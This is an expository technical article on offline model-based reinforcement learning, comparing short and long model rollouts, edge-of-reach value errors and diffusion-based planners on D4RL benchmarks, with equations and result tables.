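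Some rollouts go wrong early and others hardly at all, but a fixed length of 50 steps stops them all at the same point. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, instead stop each rollout when an ensemble's disagreement passes a threshold. With layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, their rollouts on D4RL routinely last 64 to 512 steps. These lengths show how long the networks' predictions continued to agree, but they don't measure accuracy, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

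He, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reliability-Guaranteed Sequence Modeling*, cut a transformer's rollouts with a cumulative score. In simplified notation, the score after $t$ steps is

$$\Gamma_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t} w_i D_i ,$$

where $D_i$ is the mismatch between the predicted and the true dynamics at step $i$, and the weights $w_i$ come from attention values and add up to 1 over the whole trajectory. Despite the name "cumulative reliability", a higher score means a less reliable rollout. The true dynamics are unknown offline, so a separate network stands in for them. He and colleagues train it to compress and rebuild logged transitions, and they use its rebuilding error as $D_i$, since it should rebuild unfamiliar transitions badly. The rollout stops when $\Gamma_t$ exceeds the largest rebuilding error of any logged transition.

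In a test on a small grid game with a wall in front of the goal, a model that predicts forward in time generated many trajectories that passed through the wall. A model that predicts backward from a logged state generated fewer valid trajectories than it should have, and some still crossed the wall. The proposed transformer, which also predicts backward but uses the score, generated no trajectories that crossed the wall. It combines memory with the cut-off, so this test doesn't show which of the two prevented the crossings.

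With these weights, a rollout could continue after a bad step. If ten steps have equal weight, a transition whose reconstruction error is five times the worst in the logs adds only half the threshold to the score. If the other nine steps have ordinary errors, the rollout continues, even though the bad step may be impossible.

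## Whether long or short rollouts hurt the learned policy

Rollout error lowers reward only if it changes what the robot does. Many offline methods use *background planning*, in which a policy learns from experience generated by a model and then acts without the model. A prediction error can then lower reward only if the policy learns something false from it, and the usual way to limit such errors is to keep each rollout short. The Trajectory Transformer instead does *decision-time planning*, running its model before every action.

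### The case for short rollouts

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, gave the standard argument. They designed their method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), for an agent that keeps collecting new data, but offline methods have since adopted its structure:

1. Train an ensemble of one-step models on the data.
2. Pick a real state from the data and run the current policy inside the model for $k$ steps, using a randomly chosen member of the ensemble at each step.
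3. Add the imagined steps to a pool, and use the pool to train a policy and a Q-function by bootstrapping, in which value estimates learn from other value estimates.
4. Go back to step 2 with the improved policy.

A *branched rollout* starts from a state in a real trajectory, so it doesn't have to be as long as the task. A hopper episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, but thousands of five-step rollouts from different logged states can cover every phase of it, and no prediction is more than five steps from a real state.

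The argument for branching comes from a bound on how much a model can mislead a policy. Let $\eta$ be the policy's real return and $\hat\eta$ its return inside the model. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the model's one-step error and $\epsilon_\pi$ the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Both are total variation distances, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If rollouts run for the whole task, then, after collecting terms,

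$$\eta\ \ge\ \hat\eta-2r_{\max}\,\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_m+2\,\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The square in the denominator reflects compounding, since an error can occur at any step and then spoil all later rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$, a model error of only 0.001 could cost about 20 times $r_{\max}$, a fifth of the highest return possible, even if the policy had not changed at all.

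For branched rollouts of $k$ steps, the bound simplifies to

$$\eta\ \ge\ \eta_{\text{branch}}-2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\epsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right],$$

where $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error on the states that the new policy visits. Model error now grows in proportion to $k$. The term with $\gamma^k$ shrinks as $k$ grows, because longer rollouts depend less on the old policy that supplied the starting states. Lengthening a rollout from $k$ to $k+1$ steps improves the bound as long as $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi>\epsilon_{m'}$. If the model's error is 90% of the policy's shift, the best length is 11 steps, and if it is half the shift, the best length is 69. The theory therefore favours short rollouts only when the model is poor.

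Nobody knows the model's error under the new policy, $\epsilon_{m'}$, before running that policy. When Janner and colleagues replaced it with the pessimistic value $\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi$, each extra step added at least twice as much error to their bound as it removed, so the best $k$ was zero, which means not using the model. They then measured how quickly model error rises as the policy changes. It rose more slowly when the model had more training data, and they took this to justify rollouts of nonzero length.

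In their hopper experiments, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, although single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. They judged 200-step rollouts accurate enough, but these still produced worse policies than shorter ones, so accumulated prediction error may not be the only reason long rollouts are harmful. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) mentions that longer branched rollouts can also move the training data further from the real data.

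### Penalties for uncertain predictions

MBPO's agent can correct errors in what it has learned by collecting new data, but an offline learner cannot. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) therefore adapts MBPO to fixed data by subtracting a penalty from the reward wherever the model might be wrong.

Their analysis starts from an exact expression for how much a model overrates a policy:

$$\hat\eta-\eta=\gamma\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat s')-V(s')\big]$$

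The sum follows the policy through the model. At each imagined state and action, $\hat s'$ is the next state that the model predicts, $s'$ is the one that the real environment would produce, and $V$ is the real value of each. Since no value exceeds $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the difference at each step is at most the model's error there times that number. Subtracting this worst case from every reward gives

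$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $u$ must be at least as large as the model's error. The return inside the penalised model can then never exceed the real return. Yu and colleagues also prove that the best policy in the penalised model earns at least as much, in reality, as any other policy $\pi$ minus $2\lambda$ times the total uncertainty along $\pi$'s imagined path. The behaviour policy's own path should have little uncertainty, so the learned policy should do about as well as the behaviour policy or better.

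With $\gamma=0.99$, the theoretical penalty for a model error of 0.01 cancels almost all of the largest reward a step can give. Because $u$ is unknown offline, Yu and colleagues instead use the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, and tune $\lambda$ by hand. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee. MOPO's formula uses each network's own predicted spread, which also includes randomness in the environment, whereas *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the uncertainty in methods of this type as disagreement between the models.

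On the original D4RL locomotion data, MOPO beat unpenalised MBPO on 11 of 12 datasets, with average scores of 36.7 and 23.5. The exception was hopper medium-expert, where MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO 56.0 and behaviour cloning 111.9. MOPO could still learn new behaviour despite its penalty. Given logs of HalfCheetah running and a new reward for jumping, it earned 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best logged trajectory.

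Short rollouts with an uncertainty penalty became the standard approach, and researchers have since used the penalty on physical robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines the penalty with a model trained on its own predictions.

### The same methods with a perfect model

If model errors limit these methods' performance, a perfect model should improve it. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and keeping everything else the same, including the short rollouts from logged states. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every uncertainty penalty drops to zero, and MOPO and its successors become the same algorithm.

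The table shows the result for MOBILE, the strongest of these methods at the time, and for RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose. The learned-model columns use each method's normal settings.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
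| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With the true dynamics, MOBILE's average fell from 96.7 to 38.5, and five of its nine scores fell below 20. Sims and colleagues call this complete failure, which is accurate for Walker2d and two of the Hopper datasets. It isn't accurate for HalfCheetah, where scores dropped little on two datasets and 22% on the third. Short rollouts also do little harm on HalfCheetah in later experiments. This may be because its episodes don't end when it falls, so a bad action slows it down but doesn't cut the episode short.

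Compounding error can't explain the collapse, because the true dynamics make no errors to compound.

### Edge-of-reach states

Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to the last state of each rollout. Suppose the hoppers in the logged data never lean more than 0.10 radians, and one step can add at most 0.01. A five-step rollout can then reach a lean of 0.15 only on its last step. That step, from 0.14 to 0.15, goes into the training pool, and the Q-function updates its value at 0.14 using its value at 0.15. No imagined step starts at 0.15, so no update corrects the value there.

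A state is *edge-of-reach* if some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout and no policy can reach it sooner. The Q-network's value for such a state is a guess, but training treats it as accurate. Any error in the guess also passes to earlier states. With $\gamma=0.99$, a state five steps earlier receives 95% of the error.

Training then makes the error grow. The policy learns to choose actions with high Q-values, so it moves toward edge states whose values the network overestimates. More rollouts end in those states, and the inflated values spread inwards. Because one network produces all the values, raising some of them can also raise those at the edge.

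A model that predicts falsely high rewards could also inflate the values, so Sims and colleagues checked the rewards. Their Q-values passed $10^{10}$ during training. With a discount of 0.99, a constant reward adds up to 100 times its size, so values that large would need rewards of about $10^8$ per step. The rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10. They averaged 3.96 per step on Walker2d medium-expert, the same as under the true dynamics, and were slightly below the true rewards on the two other datasets checked. The explosion therefore came from the value estimates, not from false rewards.

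The clearest test of cause used a much simpler task, in which a point moves around a plane, each action shifts its position, and the true dynamics serve as the model. Rollouts last 10 steps and the task lasts 30. The policy improved for about 25 epochs of training, then began moving toward regions where it had no data. After about 160 epochs it reached edge-of-reach states and its performance collapsed. When Sims and colleagues inserted the correct values at those states alone, which affected only 0.4% of the states in training, the policy learned the task. Doing the same on the robot tasks would require already knowing the correct values, so the evidence there is indirect.

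Part of the damage researchers had attributed to compounding error therefore comes from cutting rollouts to a few steps, which limits prediction error but also creates edge-of-reach states. The theory behind MOPO does not cover this problem because it assumes imagined rollouts run for the whole task. MBPO's bound for branched rollouts has terms for the model's error and the policy's shift, but none for errors in the learned values.

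The uncertainty penalty may have been hiding the edge-of-reach problem, because a learned model tends to be least certain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states usually are. Sims and colleagues compared MOPO's penalty with the disagreement among several Q-functions, which is high at edge-of-reach states. The correlations were 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets, so the two overlap somewhat, but much of the penalty must reflect something else.

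RAVL drops the penalty on the dynamics. It trains an ensemble of Q-functions, ten for most datasets, and uses the lowest of their values as the training target:

$$Q^n(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\min_{i}Q^i\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

The value functions agree where they have data and disagree at the edge, so taking their minimum lowers the value mainly at the edge. With the true dynamics, RAVL averaged 96.0 over the nine datasets in the table. With learned models, it averaged 77.3 over all twelve locomotion datasets, while MOBILE averaged 80.0. On these tasks, a method can therefore ignore model uncertainty and lose little performance.

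Model errors may still be harmful elsewhere. Sims and colleagues note that learned models for the main benchmarks are very accurate, so edge-of-reach effects are the larger problem there. On a harder benchmark, where the policy sees only camera images, they kept a penalty on model uncertainty because it improved RAVL's scores.

### Rollouts of several hundred steps

Longer rollouts also reduce the harm done by a bad value at the end. When a rollout lasts $H$ steps, the training target for its first state is in effect

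$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{j+1}+\gamma^H\,Q\big(\hat s_H,\pi(\hat s_H)\big).$$

The sum contains predicted rewards, and its last term contains the bootstrapped value. With $\gamma=0.99$, discounting shrinks an error in that value to 95% of its size after 5 steps, 53% after 64, 8% after 256 and 0.6% after 512. Ni and colleagues, who ran long rollouts on D4RL, base their method NEUBAY on this calculation. Long rollouts make the estimate depend less on the Q-function, which tends to be too optimistic, and more on the model, which may have drifted.

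NEUBAY avoids uncertainty penalties because they can keep a policy from trying actions missing from the data. Suppose the logs come from a player who used only one of two slot machines, and that machine pays out half the time. A policy with a large uncertainty penalty will always play the known machine. A policy that aims for the best average result over all the models that fit the data will try the unknown machine for a while and stay with it if it pays more. NEUBAY trains this second kind of policy, with a memory so that it can adapt during an episode. Without a penalty, it needs some other protection against inflated values.

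NEUBAY still uses one-step models and starts its rollouts from logged states. It trains an ensemble of 100 networks and keeps the same network for a whole rollout, whereas MBPO switches between networks at every step. Each network predicts the change in the state:

$$\hat s'=s+W^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{LN}(\psi(s,a))\big)$$

Here $\psi(s,a)$ is a list of $m$ numbers inside the network, and LN is *layer normalisation*, which rescales the list so that its length as a vector is always $\sqrt m$, whatever the input. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which can only shorten the vector. One step can therefore move the state by at most $\sqrt m\,\lVert W\rVert$, and after $H$ steps

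$$\lVert\hat s_H-s_0\rVert\le H\sqrt m\,\lVert W\rVert .$$

This bound limits how far the imagined state can move from its starting point but not how far it can be from the true state, so a rollout could satisfy the bound and still be useless for control. A small error can grow for a while when the stretching factor is above 1, as the error recursion predicts, but the imagined state cannot diverge exponentially.

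To test the effect of normalisation, Ni and colleagues trained models with and without it on six datasets and evaluated each model on three datasets of varying quality, for 18 set-ups. They fed the models logged action sequences and let the rollouts run with no cut-off. Without normalisation, the 95th-percentile error across rollouts exploded in 16 of the 18 set-ups, and the median error exploded in 12. With normalisation, neither error exploded in any set-up. The two set-ups that stayed stable without normalisation both used models trained on medium-replay data, the most varied of the training sets, and tested on random actions.

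Normalisation keeps the predictions finite but doesn't make them accurate, so NEUBAY also limits the length of each rollout. It measures uncertainty by how much the 100 networks' predictions differ, and stops a rollout when the uncertainty exceeds the highest value for any logged state and action.

In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest rollouts ran for 256 to 1,000 steps. Earlier methods used similar thresholds but also set a low limit on rollout length. For example, *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* allows at most 10 steps, according to Ni and colleagues.

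### How much the length and the cut-off each contributed

Ni and colleagues varied the rule for ending a rollout and retrained the policy each time. The table gives average scores over the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets.

| A rollout ends when | Average score |
|---|---|
| Disagreement exceeds everything in the data | 80.1 |
| Disagreement exceeds the 99.9th percentile of the data | 69.6 |
| Disagreement exceeds the 99th percentile | 45.1 |
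| Disagreement exceeds the 90th percentile | 22.5 |
| 256 steps have passed | 70.6 |
| 10 steps have passed | 24.8 |
| 3 steps have passed | 14.8 |

The 90th-percentile rule ended most rollouts within about ten steps, the usual length in earlier work. Under that rule, policies scored 5 or less on 16 of the 28 datasets in the wider comparison, none of them HalfCheetah datasets. The Q-values in the failed runs were far higher than the returns the policies earned, as the edge-of-reach account predicts.

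Rollout length made the biggest difference. Rollouts of 256 steps with no cut-off scored about 46 points more than rollouts of 10 steps. The adaptive cut-off added 9.5 points, much of it from Walker2d medium, where the score rose from 60.2 to 106.4. On HalfCheetah, a fixed length of 256 did about as well as the adaptive cut-off.

Long rollouts worked in these results because the method controlled compounding error. Every model in the table used layer normalisation, without which most rollouts of this length would have diverged, and the best version also stopped rollouts where the model became unreliable. Ni and colleagues also discuss a concurrent method, ADM-v2, which runs its rollouts for the full 1,000 steps under an uncertainty penalty. Long rollouts help ADM-v2 most when the penalty is strong. When the penalty is weak, rollouts that are too long can reduce its performance.

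On locomotion, short rollouts with a penalty can score about as well as long rollouts, and either approach can protect the policy from inflated values. MOBILE, which uses short rollouts and a penalty, averaged 80.0, while NEUBAY, which uses long rollouts, averaged 80.1. VIPO, which is also conservative, had the highest average in the comparison at 83.6.

Caution still helped on the narrow hopper medium dataset, where NEUBAY scored 54.2 and MOBILE scored 106.6. When Ni and colleagues added a modest uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY, its score rose to 105.8. Networks trained on narrow data may make the same mistakes, which a cut-off based on their disagreement cannot catch. On the more varied hopper medium-replay data, NEUBAY scored 110.6 without a penalty, the highest score in the comparison.

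All of NEUBAY's scores also depend on tuning in the simulator. For each dataset, Ni and colleagues chose the learning rate and the share of real data in training by running the trained policies in the true environment. This is common practice in the field, but a user with only logged data could not do it.

### AntMaze, where long rollouts were not enough

NEUBAY did badly on AntMaze, a set of maze tasks for a four-legged robot. It averaged 28.8 over six datasets, while the best model-based rival, LEQ, averaged 64.9. On the two datasets from the largest maze, NEUBAY scored 0.0 and 0.5.

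Rollout length was probably not the main problem. On the four datasets from the smaller mazes, tightening the cut-off from the largest disagreement in the data to the 90th percentile lowered the average score only from 43.2 to 32.7. But in the simplest maze, the tightest cut-off raised the score from 66.1 to 86.0. Even the smallest penalty lowered the average score from 43.2 to 5.0.

Ni and colleagues give two explanations. First, the agent receives no reward until it reaches the goal, so it often stays near the start or runs into nearby walls. Second, the contact between the robot's legs, the floor and the walls is hard to model over long stretches. Compounding error could contribute to the second problem, but they didn't measure it in the mazes, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate its effect from that of the missing reward.

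### Planners that do not bootstrap their values

Edge-of-reach values explode because a Q-function trains on its own output at states whose values are never updated. The Trajectory Transformer avoids this because it learns to predict reward-to-go from the returns of logged trajectories, and its imagined steps never become training data. Its estimate also cannot go beyond the range of the logged returns, because it predicts bins. Exploding values therefore can't explain its failures.

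Guiding the search with a bootstrapped Q-function, as the AntMaze version of the Trajectory Transformer does, does not necessarily bring the problem back. Its Q-function comes from Implicit Q-Learning, which trains on logged transitions. In complete logged trajectories, almost every state used as a target also starts the next transition, so its own value gets updated too. Sims and colleagues make the same point about model-free methods in general, which struggle mainly with unfamiliar actions rather than unfamiliar states.

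These planners do have a milder form of the problem. A 15-step plan ends at a predicted state that may not be in the logs, and the value estimate there may be too high. If the hopper earns a steady reward and $\gamma$ is 0.99, that estimate accounts for about 86% of the plan's predicted return. A search over hundreds of plans can therefore pick one because its final value estimate is too high, even if all 15 predicted steps are accurate. This is model exploitation, and it stays bounded because the error doesn't feed back into training.

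Removing the value estimate would remove its error, but the planner would then ignore rewards beyond the end of the rollout. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers the extreme case for policies trained on branched rollouts. Very short rollouts greatly reduce the error in cumulative reward, but if they count only the immediate reward, the policy learns to ignore later rewards.

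## Predicting many steps at once instead of one

Short rollouts limit the number of steps over which errors can compound, but the model still takes its own predictions as input. Another proposal is to keep predicted states out of the input. If a network predicts thirty steps at once, an error in the third can't become input for the fourth.

### From a list of actions straight to the outcome

In 2019 Asadi, Kim and colleagues proposed a *multi-step model*. It has a separate function for each horizon $h$, which maps the observed state and a list of planned actions directly to the state at the end of the list:

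$$\hat s_h=\hat f_h(s_0,a_0,a_1,\dots,a_{h-1})$$

The state $s_0$ is always real, so the inherited part of the error recursion disappears and the only error is that of a single call to $\hat f_h$. Asadi and colleagues found that this model led to better value estimates and action choices than a one-step model applied repeatedly.

A one-step model with an error of 0.01 and a stretching factor of 1.05 can be off by 0.22 after 15 steps. A function that predicts 15 steps ahead directly could therefore have twenty times the error per call and still match that worst case.

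But the 15-step function is much harder to learn. For the hopper, a one-step model takes 14 numbers as input and a 15-step model takes 56. If each of the hopper's three torques could only be forward or backward, there would be 8 possible actions for one step and about 35 trillion possible action sequences for 15 steps, while D4RL's medium dataset holds a million steps. A one-step model can handle a new sequence by chaining familiar steps, but a multi-step model has to generalise to the whole sequence.

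The separate functions can also make inconsistent predictions. The formula doesn't link $\hat f_{10}$ to $\hat f_{11}$, so the model could predict that the hopper's foot is on the ground at step 10 and well above it 0.008 seconds later. Later planners that generate many steps together are designed to prevent such mismatches by letting neighbouring steps influence each other.

### Refining a whole plan from noise

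A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. Training takes a real trajectory $\tau^0$, mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ at a randomly chosen level $i$ to get $\tau^i$, and fits a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to guess the noise:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E\,\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,i)\big\rVert^2$$

To generate something new, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, turned this into a planner called Diffuser. They write a plan as a grid with one column per time step and treat the actions as extra rows below the states, so a 32-step hopper plan has 14 rows and 32 columns. A decision then goes as follows:

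1. The planner fills the whole grid with random noise.
2. The network estimates the noise in every column together, which gives a slightly cleaner grid $\mu$.
3. A second network $J$ predicts the plan's return. The planner shifts $\mu$ in the direction that raises this prediction and adds a little fresh noise.
4. The planner overwrites the first state in the grid with the state it has just observed.
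5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left, executes the first action, and starts again from the next real state.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to drawing the next version of the plan from

$$\tau^{i-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu+\alpha\,\Sigma\,\nabla J(\mu),\;\Sigma\big),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the amount of noise at that level and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the predicted return steers the plan.

In each pass, the network adjusts each time step using only nearby steps, both earlier and later. Over many passes, these adjustments spread until distant parts of the plan are consistent with each other. This also lets Diffuser join pieces of different trajectories. After training only on straight paths, it generated V-shaped ones by switching from one path to another where they cross.

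Diffuser still has a feedback loop, because each denoising pass takes the previous pass's output as its input. But the number of passes doesn't grow with the length of the plan, and a later pass can correct any time step, whereas an autoregressive planner never revises a token it has already generated.

Janner and colleagues give a second reason for not generating a plan in time order. If the plan has to end at a goal, the next state depends partly on a later one. Diffuser therefore fixes the first and last states and fills in everything between them, much as an image model fills in a missing patch of a photograph.

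Diffuser, which predicts many steps at once, was tested on Maze2D, a set of D4RL tasks in which a point has to cross a maze and the only reward is at the goal, often hundreds of steps away. It averaged 119.5 over three mazes, while IQL, the best model-free method in the comparison, averaged 47.0. Diffuser executed its plans without replanning, so they must have been fairly accurate from start to finish.

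The same experiment included a planner with no prediction error, which tried many random variations of an action sequence inside the true simulator. It averaged 16.2, because random variations almost never reach a distant goal. Much of Diffuser's advantage on Maze2D must therefore come from finding good plans rather than from reducing compounding error.

A further test supports this reading. Janner and colleagues used Diffuser as an ordinary dynamics model inside the same kind of sampling planner, and it performed no better than acting at random. They concluded that Diffuser works because it combines modelling and planning in one process, not because its open-loop predictions are better. That conclusion is in tension with the paper's other claim, that Diffuser scales to long horizons because it avoids the compounding errors of one-step models.

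On D4RL's nine locomotion datasets, Diffuser averaged 77.5, compared with 78.9 for the Trajectory Transformer and 77.6 for CQL. If errors in generated tokens were greatly lowering the Trajectory Transformer's scores on these tasks, Diffuser should have scored higher, because it predicts all the steps of a plan together instead of feeding each generated token back into the model.

### Coarse plans and uneven noise

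Two designs from 2024 keep generating in time order but shorten the chain or make it more tolerant of mistakes.

*Planning Transformer* (Clinton and Lieck, 2024) extends the Decision Transformer. Before choosing any action, its network generates a few *planning tokens*, which describe the agent's state at widely spaced future moments. The network then generates actions one by one, with the plan as part of its input, and replans every 10 to 50 steps. Planning tokens depend on one another, so an error in one can still cause errors in others, but planning a path of several hundred steps might take ten predictions instead of hundreds.

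On the medium-sized AntMaze with varied starting points, the model scored 85.4 with plans and 41 without them, while the original Decision Transformer scored 0.0. On the medium-replay hopper data, plans helped only slightly. Clinton and Lieck attribute the gains to less compounding error. But the Decision Transformer never feeds predicted states to itself, so the only compounding error that plans could reduce is drift during execution. The plan also gives the policy a direction, which would help in a maze even without compounding error.

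Their other experiments show that the form of the plan strongly affects the score. On the largest standard maze, planning tokens spaced equally in time scored 47.4, while tokens spaced equally along the path scored 81.3. Writing the planned positions relative to the current position, instead of in fixed coordinates, raised the score from 51.6 to 82.3. All of these plans came from a chain of predictions, so the chain alone can't explain gaps this wide.

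*Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Martí Monsó and colleagues, 2024) combines time order with diffusion by giving each time step its own noise level. An ordinary diffusion planner uses the same level for every step in a plan. A next-step model is the case where the past has no noise and the next step has the maximum. Diffusion Forcing trains one network on random mixtures of levels, so the user can choose a noise schedule after training. For example, the near future can be almost clean while the far future is still noisy, which suits a planner that will replan before it gets there.

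The scheme should also weaken the feedback loop. When the network generates step by step, the program can label its earlier outputs as slightly noisy, and the network has learned in training to rely less on noisy inputs. A small change in such an input then changes the output less, which should lower the stretching factor $L$ in the error recursion. The drawback is some loss of accuracy when the earlier outputs happen to be right.

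### The Diffusion World Model's horizon sweep

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked in *Diffusion World Model* whether joint prediction stops errors from growing with the horizon. Their model takes a logged state, a logged action and a target return, and generates the following states and rewards all at once, but not the future actions. A Q-function then learns from a target that adds up $H$ predicted rewards and the bootstrapped value of the last predicted state, and a policy learns from the Q-function. During execution, the policy acts without the model.

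The horizon test used the diffusion model trained on 32-step sequences, with $H$ ranging from 1 to 31. For comparison, the same kinds of policy were trained with a one-step model and horizons of 1 to 5. With the one-step model, returns fell as the horizon grew, and the best horizon was one or two steps on most of the nine D4RL locomotion tasks. With the diffusion model, returns held up at horizons of up to 31 steps. These are the diffusion model's normalized scores, averaged over the nine tasks, with IQL and with TD3+BC, which learns a Q-function while keeping the policy close to the logged actions.

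| Simulation horizon $H$ | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model with IQL | 53.0 | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| Diffusion model with TD3+BC | 47.4 | 53.6 | 55.0 | 58.9 | 58.3 |

Long horizons did not hurt performance, but with IQL almost all the benefit came by the third step. Ding and colleagues went back to sequences of 8 steps for their main results because longer ones added little. Sequences of 32 steps raised the IQL version's score from 57 to 61 but lowered the TD3+BC version's from 68 to 60.

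The diffusion model averaged 64.3 with 8-step sequences across the nine tasks and three underlying methods, while the one-step model averaged 44.6. The paper reports this as a 44% gain. Ding includes the experiment in the 2026 thesis *Reinforcement Learning*.

| Underlying method | No model | One-step model | Transformer model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 69.3 | 36.8 | 44.2 | 67.9 |
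| IQL | 60.1 | 43.2 | 51.9 | 64.1 |
| Q-learning with an uncertainty penalty | | 53.7 | | 61.0 |

The diffusion model's gain over the one-step model is 85% with TD3+BC, 48% with IQL and only 14% with the penalised method, which borrows MOPO's idea. With that penalty, the one-step model did better than the diffusion model on the medium hopper data (63 against 50) and on Walker2d medium-replay (62 against 35). Adding a one-step model to TD3+BC nearly halved its score, and using the diffusion model instead brought it back to about its level without any model.

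Compounding error can't account for all of that loss. Ding and colleagues tried several horizons for each method, including one step, where the model makes a single prediction from a logged state and action, so error can't compound. If that setting had matched plain TD3+BC, the one-step column would show a score near 69. Something else contributed to the loss, perhaps the model's one-step error or the shorter training. The policies that used a one-step model trained for 200,000 iterations, while those that used no model trained for a million.

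The falling curve for longer horizons has a second possible cause. In a one-step rollout, the policy under training chooses every imagined action after the first. It can steer the rollout to edge-of-reach states, which Sims and colleagues found harmful even when the model is perfect. In the diffusion model's rollouts, the policy chooses an action only at the last state. The generated futures resemble the logs however much the policy changes, so a longer horizon doesn't take them further from the data. Ding and colleagues regard this as a strength because it keeps value estimates close to the logged behaviour. But it means that the horizon sweep changes where the actions come from as well as how the states are predicted.

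They also measured prediction error directly, on Walker2d medium-expert. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted state.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step model | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 1.24 | 1.49 |
| Diffusion model | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The one-step model was more accurate for the first three steps, and the diffusion model was more accurate from the fourth. The square root of the one-step model's error rises steadily by roughly 0.2 per step, as the recursion gives for a stretching factor near 1. The diffusion model's error jumps early and then stays almost flat, even though the model received only the first logged action, while the one-step model received the logged action at every step. This is the best evidence in the paper that joint prediction limits error growth, but it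 comes from one task, and the spread between samples was about as large as the averages.

Jackson and colleagues take up the objection that a diffusion model's futures ignore the policy. Since a new policy changes only the action probabilities, the probability of a trajectory under it equals its probability under the behaviour policy times a correction:

$$p_\pi(\tau)=p_{\beta}(\tau)\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

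A diffusion model trained on the logs supplies $p_\beta(\tau)$. Jackson and colleagues drop the denominators because they are unknown and because a long product of such ratios has high variance. At every denoising pass, they shift the generated actions towards ones more likely under $\pi$, while the diffusion model moves the whole trajectory back towards the logs.

The resulting trajectories were as probable under the new policy as those from an ensemble of one-step models, and they followed the simulator's dynamics more closely. This comparison is fairer than the horizon sweep. TD3+BC also scored 11.2% higher on locomotion when trained on this generated data than when trained on the real data.

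### Impossible steps in plausible plans

Does joint generation abolish compounding error? Inside the model, the chain from one predicted state to the next is gone. But a plan still has to work in the real system. Let $\delta_k=\hat s_{k+1}-f(\hat s_k,a_k)$ be the amount by which the plan's step $k$ breaks the real dynamics $f$. If a robot starts in the plan's first state and carries out the planned actions without looking, its distance from the plan obeys

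$$e_{k+1}\le L_f\,e_k+\lVert\delta_k\rVert,$$

where $L_f$ is again the real system's stretching factor. This is the same recursion as before, so a plan's errors can grow just as fast when the robot carries it out, however the network generated it.

Joint generation can still improve the inputs to this recursion. A learned model that is more sensitive to changes in state than the real system no longer amplifies errors further. If the whole plan stays close to the logged data, it also avoids the growing errors that an autoregressive rollout makes after drifting into unfamiliar states.

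The diffusion model's error grows with the number of steps it predicts. With the same number of denoising passes, Ding and colleagues' models had an average squared error of 0.87 over 7 predicted steps and 5.07 over 31, across the nine tasks. Some of this growth comes from uncertainty about which actions the logged controller will take. For the 8-step model, error fell from 2.8 with one denoising pass to 0.87 with three and 0.85 with five, so repeated denoising seems to correct errors more than it compounds them.

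Predicting many steps at once also changes where errors appear. An autoregressive rollout drifts, so its last state may be far from where the real system would be. A jointly generated plan with a fixed start and goal can't drift from either end, so any mismatch appears in the steps between them. In the two-corridor maze, a planner given a fixed start and goal and only 15 steps will still produce a complete plan, but with a step through the wall, which no logged walker ever hit.

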